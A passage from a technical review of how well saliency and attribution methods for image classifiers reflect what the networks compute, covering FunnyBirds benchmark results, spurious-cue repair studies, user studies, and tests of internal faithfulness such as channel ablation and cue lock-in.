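| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Neither masking nor gradient methods performed best overall. RISE ranked first on the transformer, Grad-CAM on VGG16, and integrated gradients on ResNet-50, where every method scored close to chance. Hesse and colleagues describe correctness as a weakness of all the methods they examined.

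Other checks favoured integrated gradients over RISE on all three networks. One set tested whether the highlighted parts were enough to keep the label, whether removing them changed it, and whether the map left out unimportant parts. Another tested whether the map shifted to the right parts when it was made for a different species. Hesse and colleagues suggest that RISE's maps are too coarse for such small parts. LIME did about as well as integrated gradients at finding the important parts, but the team treated its output as a yes-or-no mask, so there was no ranking to score.

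The artificial patches that RISE and LIME put over an image may also have handicapped them. Training had made the networks familiar with missing parts but not with these patches, and the reference ranking came from images with missing parts. Occluding one part at a time with the renderer would have matched the reference by construction.

That reference also has limits. With only 50 species, two or three parts are often enough to identify a bird. If a network can recognise a bird from either its tail or its wings, both parts appear unimportant, like the dog's head and body under occlusion. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each part as if the network processed it separately, though real networks may not.

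Hesse and colleagues also examined a counterfactual method that swaps patches of a network's internal features between pictures of two bird species until the label changes. When the two birds had the same pose and differed in only one part, the method made an average of 1.65 swaps between areas that didn't show the same part. In one example, it swapped the patch around one bird's eye with another bird's neck. Hesse and colleagues call such swaps meaningless to people, which criticizes their plausibility. The swaps did change the network's answer, so they may be faithful to a network that doesn't distinguish parts as people do.

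### Later results on FunnyBirds

Scores for the standard networks have improved unevenly since 2023. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested six gradient-based methods. Their own method, which changes how integrated gradients weights the slopes along its path, was the best at finding a complete set of important parts on all three networks, but was less successful at ranking them. On ResNet-50, the highest correctness of any method was 0.615, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.23. SmoothGrad had the highest correctness on the other two networks, at 0.709 and 0.780. Small differences between methods mean little, because Hesse and colleagues found that retraining the same network could change a correctness score by 0.03.

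Networks with built-in explanations don't solve the problem either. *SIC* (2025) introduces a model that classifies images by their similarity to examples. It scored 0.72 for correctness, compared with 0.76 for an older design called BagNet. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so a map of the patches is close to its computation. *ProtoQuant* (2026) reports the best FunnyBirds results in its comparison, which included only models that explain a decision by pointing to typical parts. *FunnyNodules* (2025) applies the FunnyBirds approach to artificial medical images.

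Lei You's results raise a doubt about using FunnyBirds' removal test as the reference. Lei You ranked parts by how much the score changed after removing them with the renderer, in-painting them or replacing them with background texture. A simple method that ranks parts by the score change when the renderer removes them had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from FunnyBirds' own removal test, but only 0.32 with the rankings from in-painting and background texture. For those two, the average correlation was 0.30 for RISE, 0.27 for integrated gradients, −0.05 for SmoothGrad and 0.41 for Lei You's own method. That method reveals the complete bird and the altered one step by step and counts the score differences that have the same sign as the final difference.

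The correct ranking therefore depends on what replaces a removed part, even in FunnyBirds, which was built to provide a known answer. The networks had learned to handle missing parts but not smudged ones, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the unfamiliar replacements. The renderer is still the best reference for how the network treats a bird without a beak, but a high FunnyBirds score doesn't show that a map would predict the effect of any other edit to the beak.

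### Finding a cue and training it away

An explanation that correctly identifies a spurious cue should help someone fix the classifier. Delzer and Bender tested this on nine training sets, comparing two ways of finding the cue. Most of the sets had only 800 images, with as few as eight for a combination of label and cue that went against the usual pattern.

The first uses a program called SpRAy, which makes an attribution map for every image and groups similar maps together. A person then checks whether any group reflects the cue. Four repair methods use the resulting labels. One retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of each combination, and another penalises the network for responding to the cue.

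The second, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses edits from the smooth counterfactual explorer and the same kind of repair that its gain score measures. A teacher selects the edits that changed the network's answer but not the true class, and CFKD adds the edited images to the training set with their original labels.

SpRAy produced usable groups for only five of the nine training sets and failed on both sets in which gender was the cue. Even where it worked, it sometimes needed extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know about the cue could have repeated the result. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations for those five sets. For the repair methods that need labels, it gives the best of the four.

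| Task and cue | No repair | Best with SpRAy labels | Best with true cue labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background, version 1 | 51.1% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Brightness of a square; background, version 2 | 68.1% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 64.6% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 75.4% | 77.5% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
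| Stage of an ovarian follicle; its size | 72.5% | 78.3% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine sets, even though the other methods had the true cue labels. For blond hair, it raised accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2% in one version, while the best of the other methods reached 78.6%. On the tissue images in the table, it didn't help, and accuracy for the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

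The comparison gives CFKD a large advantage. Its teacher was meant to be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This made the teacher reliable, and the SpRAy route had no equivalent. Bender also helped devise CFKD and the program that makes its edits. Each training set had only one starting network, and the validation data often contained only two images of a rare combination, which made it hard to choose the best settings. This may be why imperfect SpRAy labels did better than the true ones in the first row.

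These results also indirectly test the edits. An adversarial edit would fool the network without changing the class, so the teacher would send it back just as it would an edit to the background. But accuracy on the squares rose from 51.1% to 94.5%, which training on invisible noise is unlikely to achieve, so many of the edits must have changed the brightness of the background. The test is harsher on SpRAy, because an individual map can be right even when the program fails to sort the maps into useful groups.

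### Classifiers with no planted cue

Of the five kinds of images Delzer and Bender used, only the follicle images had no cue added or strengthened. The correct way to tell a growing follicle from a dormant one is to count its layers of cells, but growing follicles are also usually larger. The unrepaired network was right 84.5% of the time overall and 48.1% for the worst combination of stage and size. This suggests that the network relied on size, but it is weaker evidence than a cue score because small growing follicles may be harder to classify for other reasons. Changing the size of a follicle while keeping its layers the same would be a better check.

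Lei You tested 72 networks, including 24 ordinary classifiers trained by other people, on photographs that showed the same object against different backgrounds. The aim was to find out how well different measurements could predict a network's reactions to new backgrounds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six kinds of attribution map together scored 0.74, while measurements of how the output changed as the two versions of a photograph gradually appeared scored 0.86. The output measurements had an advantage because they also involved changing the background. The maps still contained some information about ordinary networks, and combining them with the output measurements raised the score to 0.92.

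Planted cues are usually easier to find than natural ones, since a tag has a definite place and is either there or not. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which an attribution map can't highlight. In Delzer and Bender's study, SpRAy could find differences in background brightness but not gender, which involves many features of a face. Success with a tag is therefore weak evidence that a method would find a subtler cue. Failure is more informative, because if a method highlights the tag in networks that ignore it, there is little reason to trust its highlights in an untested network.

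When there is no planted cue, researchers often turn to experts, who can judge only some aspects of an explanation. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated counterfactual images from real scans, and that the images contained clinically meaningful information. This is good evidence that the generator had learned what eye diseases look like, but much weaker evidence about the classifier, because a good generator might add a typical lesion even if the classifier had responded to something else.

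### What people do with explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and some had been told which spurious cues to look for. Participants rated the classifier from 1 (definitely not ready) to 5 (definitely ready). One group saw SmoothGrad maps. Another saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the researcher specifies, such as stripes. A third saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a fourth saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

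| Explanation | Normal, not told | Relies on cue, not told | Normal, told | Relies on cue, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who had been told about the cues and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty classifier. They had the most help, since TCAV had tested the suspicious concept by name. People who had not been told about the cues but saw SmoothGrad or TCAV results gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale and one point lower than the normal classifier's rating. A classifier rated 3 might well go into use.

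The normal classifier is an important control. The students in the wolf-and-husky study saw only a classifier that depended on snow, so we can't tell how many would have suspected a sound classifier whose maps also highlighted some snow.

People may also prefer an explanation because it matches what they already expect, which Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* can make it seem easier to understand. This could affect altered images as well as saliency maps. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, see promise in altered images for medicine, where the relevant information is often a texture or structure. But a realistic lesion in an altered image may convince a doctor who expects to see one, even when the classifier relies on features produced by the scanner.

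People's ratings of whether a classifier is ready for use depend on their caution and general trust in computers as well as their understanding of the classifier. Asking them to predict what the classifier will do would test that understanding more directly. After seeing explanations for some dog photographs, they could look at a new one and say whether adding a tag would change the label. Researchers can check the answer by running the classifier, without judging whether the explanation looks sensible. The test should include classifiers that ignore the tag, and a group that sees only the predictions. If people who see the explanations expect the tag to matter in every classifier, they have learned to suspect tags but still can't tell which classifiers use them.

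## Checking whether the same internal computation is at work

Adding a tag to an X-ray and rerunning the classifier shows whether the tag can change the answer, but not how the network reached its answer for the original X-ray. Two different computations, such as min(1, x₁ + x₂) and the program that sometimes skips x₂, can respond identically to every removal, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network.

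*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness in an attribution map. Output faithfulness means that the highlighted pixels control the classifier's score when the rest of the image is edited. Internal faithfulness means that they do so through the internal features that produced the original answer. Zhang and McMillan call it pathway rerouting when an edited image gets the original label through different internal features. For example, the network might recognise the dog in the intact photograph by its muzzle, but label a scatter of dog-coloured pixels on a grey canvas "dog" because they activate filters for fur texture.

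Testing for this requires working with the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the logits. Every convolutional layer produces a stack of channels, the grids of filter responses that Grad-CAM combines. Anyone with a copy of the network can stop it partway, change some of the values in these channels and let it continue. Setting a channel to zero makes the later layers behave as if its filter had found nothing. Replacing values with those the network computed for another image is called activation patching.

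### Masks made to win the insertion test

Zhang and McMillan first built a method whose only aim is a high insertion score. Ensemble quantile optimization (EQO) learns five masks for each photograph, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of it. Each mask m has values between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts them to minimise

−f(m · photograph + (1 − m) · fill) + 0.1 · |sum of m − target number of pixels|

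Here f is the logit of the original class. Each smaller mask has to fit inside the next larger one, and the map is the average of all five masks. The fill is a plain colour that changes at random at every step, so the masks can't adapt to a single colour.

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network, EQO had an insertion area of 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best established methods. The test used only EQO's ranking of the pixels and kept or replaced each pixel completely, so the high scores didn't depend on half-transparent masks. But the highlighted pixels were scattered in tiny fragments. In the 100 photographs checked, the largest connected piece contained an average of 2.4% of the highlighted pixels.

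EQO had the worst deletion areas of all the methods on these photographs, at 0.185 and 0.207, so reporting both areas would have given some warning. Subtracting one area from the other, as Blücher and colleagues recommend, would not have been enough, because EQO would still have come first on both networks.

### Turning off the channels behind the original answer

The next step was to find out which channels the original prediction had depended on. For each intact photograph, Zhang and McMillan searched the last block of convolutional layers, which has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50:

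1. Set each channel to zero in turn and record the probability of the original class.
2. Leave the channel with the largest effect at zero.
3. Repeat with the remaining channels until the probability is at most half its original value.

They then repeated the insertion test with the selected channels held at zero throughout, and calculated

ρ = insertion area with the channels at zero / ordinary insertion area

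A ratio near 1 means that the classifier's answer on the partial images hardly depended on the channels behind its original answer. By comparison, the intact photograph keeps at most half its probability when those channels are off, because the search stops only once the probability has fallen to half or less.

| Method | Insertion area, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion area, ResNet-50 | ρ, ResNet-50 |
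|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| EQO with strict filter | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| EQO with looser filter | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 |

The last two rows are for a remedy described below. Every method except plain EQO had a ratio between about 0.34 and 0.46. Multiplying EQO's average ratio by its average insertion area suggests that it still scored roughly 0.58 on VGG16 without the channels, more than any established method scored with them.

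The search stops when the probability has halved, so some channels that also supported the original answer stay on. A map that relied on those channels would wrongly look rerouted. Zhang and McMillan therefore also continued the search on VGG16 until only a quarter of the probability was left. EQO's ratio fell only to 0.73, while the ratios for the other methods they tested this way fell to between 0.21 and 0.28, so the leftover channels can't account for most of the difference.

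A high ratio could also mean that EQO uses the original channels but increases their contributions. Suppose two channels contribute 4 and 3 to the "dog" logit, and the "cat" logit is 5. Removing the first channel lowers the probability of "dog" from 88% to 12%. If a mask doubles both contributions and leaves the "cat" logit at 5, removing the first channel lowers the probability only from nearly 100% to 73%, even though the network still uses the same two channels in the same proportions.

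Cosine similarity compares the patterns of hidden values while ignoring their overall strength, and is 1 when the patterns are identical. In the last block of VGG16, the similarity between the partial images and the intact photograph was 0.34 for EQO and 0.56 for RISE. On ResNet-50 the difference was smaller (0.59 against 0.65), so amplification may explain more of the result there. Integrated gradients had lower similarities than EQO on both networks, but an unusual internal pattern is a sign of rerouting only when the score is high, and the partial images from integrated gradients mostly failed to get the original label.

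### Drawing classes on a black image

Zhang and McMillan also ran the methods on an entirely black image. They chose a target class, optimised a mask for it, applied the mask and checked whether the network now gave the target as its top label. They repeated this for each of the 999 classes other than the one the network originally gave the black image.

EQO produced the requested label for 94.7% of the classes on VGG16, 97.1% on ResNet-50 and 99.5% on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. This test used the average colour as the fill, so a mask could create patterns in black and grey. Because there was nothing to reveal, the mask itself must have supplied all the evidence for the class.

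A search with enough freedom can find accidental patterns that raise the score of nearly every class. This weakens the argument that supporting regions are fairly safe from artefacts because few such patterns exist for any particular class. FIDO had less freedom because it used coarser masks and in-painted fill. The test doesn't prove that EQO drew such patterns on ordinary photographs, where real evidence was available, but together with the channel results it makes this likely.

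### A filter that keeps hidden values near the originals

ClipGrad addresses this by filtering the gradients that EQO uses to improve its masks. At each convolutional layer, the program compares every hidden value with the one the intact photograph produced. If the next update would move a hidden value farther from its original, the program sets that part of the gradient to zero. For example, if a hidden value was 2 for the intact photograph and is now 3, ClipGrad blocks an update that would raise it further but allows one that would lower it. ClipGrad doesn't change the network's weights or its forward computation.

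This strict version brought the ratio down to the range of the established methods. It also cut the success rate on black images to 0.1% or less on all six networks tested. But the insertion area fell from 0.729 to 0.512 on VGG16 and from 0.849 to 0.590 on ResNet-50. A looser version, which only stops filters that were inactive on the photograph from becoming active, reduced the insertion area less. Both versions still had higher insertion areas than the established methods and better deletion areas than plain EQO.

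Another version, which only prevents hidden values from falling below their originals, shows why one check is not enough. On VGG16 its ratio of 0.424 was unremarkable, but on black images it produced the requested class 95.2% of the time.

The channel test also worked less well on the transformer, where Zhang and McMillan masked patch tokens instead of channels. EQO had a ratio of 0.453 and the strictly filtered version had 0.397, but two established methods had ratios of 0.467 and 0.462. The evidence for rerouting on DeiT-Small therefore comes mainly from the black images and the changed hidden values.

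### Following a cue through the layers

Zhang and McMillan compared the computation for partial images with that for the whole photograph. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) instead traced one cue through the network to find out how long an intervention at the place where it entered can still undo its effect.

Wang and Lu used two sets of composite photographs. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the bird. UrbanCars shows urban and country cars with two cues, the background and an extra object, each of which matches the car 95% of the time. Because the images are composites, they could replace a background or remove an object without changing the bird or car. They kept only pairs of original and edited images in which removing the cue lowered the logit of the originally predicted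 class by at least 0.5.

For each pair, the researchers ran both images through the network. At one layer, they replaced the original image's hidden values at the cue's position with those from the cue-free image, then ran the remaining layers. They did this separately at 17 points in ResNet-50 and 13 in a vision transformer.

The first of their two measures, locality, is the share of the difference between the two runs that is still at the cue's position:

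locality = size of the difference at the cue's position / size of the difference everywhere

The second, withdrawability, is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes:

withdrawability = (z − z_replaced) / (z − z_without)

Here z is the logit for the original image, z_without is the logit for the image without the cue, and z_replaced is the logit after replacing the hidden values at the cue's position. A value of 1 means that this replacement changes the logit as much as removing the cue from the image does, and a value of 0 means that it leaves the logit unchanged.

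### Why a cue's influence moves

Each position in a convolutional layer combines values from neighbouring positions in the layer before. With filters three positions wide, information can move one position per layer in every direction, and faster after downsampling. In a transformer, a single layer can pass information from any token to any other.

In a toy network with two positions, the bird's position starts with 2 units of evidence for "water bird" and the background's position starts with 3. The first layer adds a third of the background's evidence to the bird's position, the second layer adds the remaining two thirds, and the output is the resulting total at the bird's position. The network outputs 5 for the intact image and 2 for an image with a neutral background.

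| Where the background values are replaced | Output | Withdrawability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the image | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first layer | 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| After the second layer | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After the second layer, changing the activations at the background's position has no effect, because the bird's position already contains the evidence. But the background still caused 3 of the 5 units, and removing it from the image removes all 3.

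In Wang and Lu's paper, the effect of a cue that the network has already processed persists when someone then changes only the hidden values at the cue's old position. The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, is easy to misread as a claim about cues missing from the image. Replacing a cue's pixels at the input undoes its entire effect by definition, so the findings don't weaken the case for removing things at the input.

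Maps drawn from late layers, such as Grad-CAM's, could highlight the bird even when the water determined the classifier's answer, if evidence from the water has moved to the bird's position by the last convolutional layer.

### Results on birds and cars

Wang and Lu call a cue locked in when withdrawability drops to 0.2 or less and stays there for at least three consecutive tested layers. Depth in the table runs from 0 at the first tested layer to 1 at the last.

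| Images | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Locality fell first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds | Vision transformer | 93.1% | 0.57 | 88.5% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 79.6% |
| UrbanCars | Vision transformer | 89.4% | 0.62 | 82.9% |

The order of events depends partly on the thresholds. Locality counts as having fallen when it reaches half its starting value, and withdrawability when it reaches 0.2.

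Some lock-in is also unavoidable, because a standard vision transformer reads its answer from one extra token that belongs to no patch. Replacing patch tokens after the last layer therefore can't change the answer. The result is still informative because replacing them usually stopped controlling the answer well before that layer.

The finding is more surprising for ResNet-50 and deserves an independent replication. This network averages its last grids over all positions and calculates the logits from the averages, so withdrawability at the last layer is exactly the share of the effect that comes from the cue's position. If a background is still locked in at that layer, at least 80% of its effect must come from positions outside the background, even when the background covers most of the picture.

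In Wang and Lu's controls, neither swapping one water background for another nor replacing values at random positions elsewhere produced the same pattern. The random-position control excluded pairs whose background filled more than half the image, because the random region had to match the cue in size without overlapping it. Enlarging the replaced region delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it. The depths of lock-in under two ways of choosing the new background had a rank correlation of 0.79 over 2,312 pairs.

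Wang and Lu also trained a small network to reconstruct the cue-free hidden values and insert them at a layer chosen for each image. Averaged over both classifiers, accuracy on the worst combination of label and cue rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. The best correction before lock-in gave 6 to 9 points more than the best one after it. They take this as independent support for the boundary, but they trained the network only at layers before lock-in, which may partly explain why it did worse at later layers.

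### Zero is also a fill

Setting a channel to zero raises the same problem inside the network as painting a region black does in the image. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how far zero can be from a neutral value. They studied language models that judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. If a neuron has the value a for one statement and a′ for its partner, then setting it to v gives a dose of

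λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its own value, −1 if it gets the value it has for the paired statement, and 0 if it is set halfway between the two. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 4 for the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −5, which is far past both 0, where the signal for "true" is removed, and −1, where the neuron has the value that the false statement would produce.

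The problem is probably milder in Zhang and McMillan's experiment. In the last block of VGG16 and ResNet-50, zero is an ordinary value that means a filter detected nothing. Zhang and McMillan rejected average values as replacements because they sometimes added evidence and pushed the ratio above 1. Setting the same number of random channels to zero left the insertion areas almost unchanged, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.00. This is a weak control, because a random channel may have contributed little anyway. A better one would use channels that respond as strongly as the selected ones but support other classes. Still, every method was tested with the same zeros, so the zeros alone don't explain why EQO's score held up.

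Values from a matching image are a more natural replacement, but they require such an image. Zhang and McMillan didn't try them. Wang and Lu compared three replacements at the cue's position. Zeros left 47% of the distance between the original prediction and the cue-free one, average values left 38%, and values from the cue-free image left 19%. The last method had an advantage because its values came from the same run that produced the cue-free prediction.

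### Redundant routes

A network may have several routes to the same answer, and turning one off can change what the others do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, a later one had a larger effect. In the middle layers, this and other adjustments restored about 70% of the lost logit. This makes it unclear whether to attribute the answer to the disabled layer or to the layers that made up for its loss.

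Ahmad and colleagues argue that such compensation comes from components that always push against the answer, in proportion to the signal from the main ones, rather than from a reaction to damage. When the main signal weakens, so does the opposition. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a reliable relationship with the main signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and they had selected the components for their connection with words about truth.

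Compensation could raise Zhang and McMillan's ratio even if the map has no fault. It can do little in ResNet-50, because only an average and one layer of weights follow the block they altered. Redundancy in the photograph is harder to rule out. If a dog's head and body each suffice for the label, a map that keeps only the body will depend less on the head's channels, even though the body's channels were also active in the original computation. A moderately high ratio therefore doesn't show that a map is wrong, and Zhang and McMillan set no threshold. Their evidence against EQO is strong because EQO's ratio is about twice that of any other method on these two networks, and because EQO could also draw classes on a black image.

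### When the output is enough

Many people don't need to know which internal computation a classifier used. A hospital that wants to know whether a tag can change a diagnosis only needs a cue score like the one Adebayo and colleagues used. If the score is high, the hospital has a reason to stop using the classifier, whichever channels were involved. Someone with access only to the outputs can't test the internal computation anyway.

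The common measures of faithfulness also check explanations only against the model's output. Sarpong and Commey note that these measures are not equivalent, and that any method with completeness automatically passes one of them, which checks whether the attributions add up to the total change in output.

The network's internal computation matters to someone who claims that the network called this photograph a dog because of the muzzle, or who plans to repair the network by changing the responsible channels. An insertion score alone can't justify the claim or the repair, especially if the explanation method optimises that score. For such a method, the black-image test is a sensible first check because it doesn't require searching for channels or making a copy of the photograph without the cue. If the method can produce a pattern on a black image that the network classifies as a dog, it may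 have done the same on the photograph.
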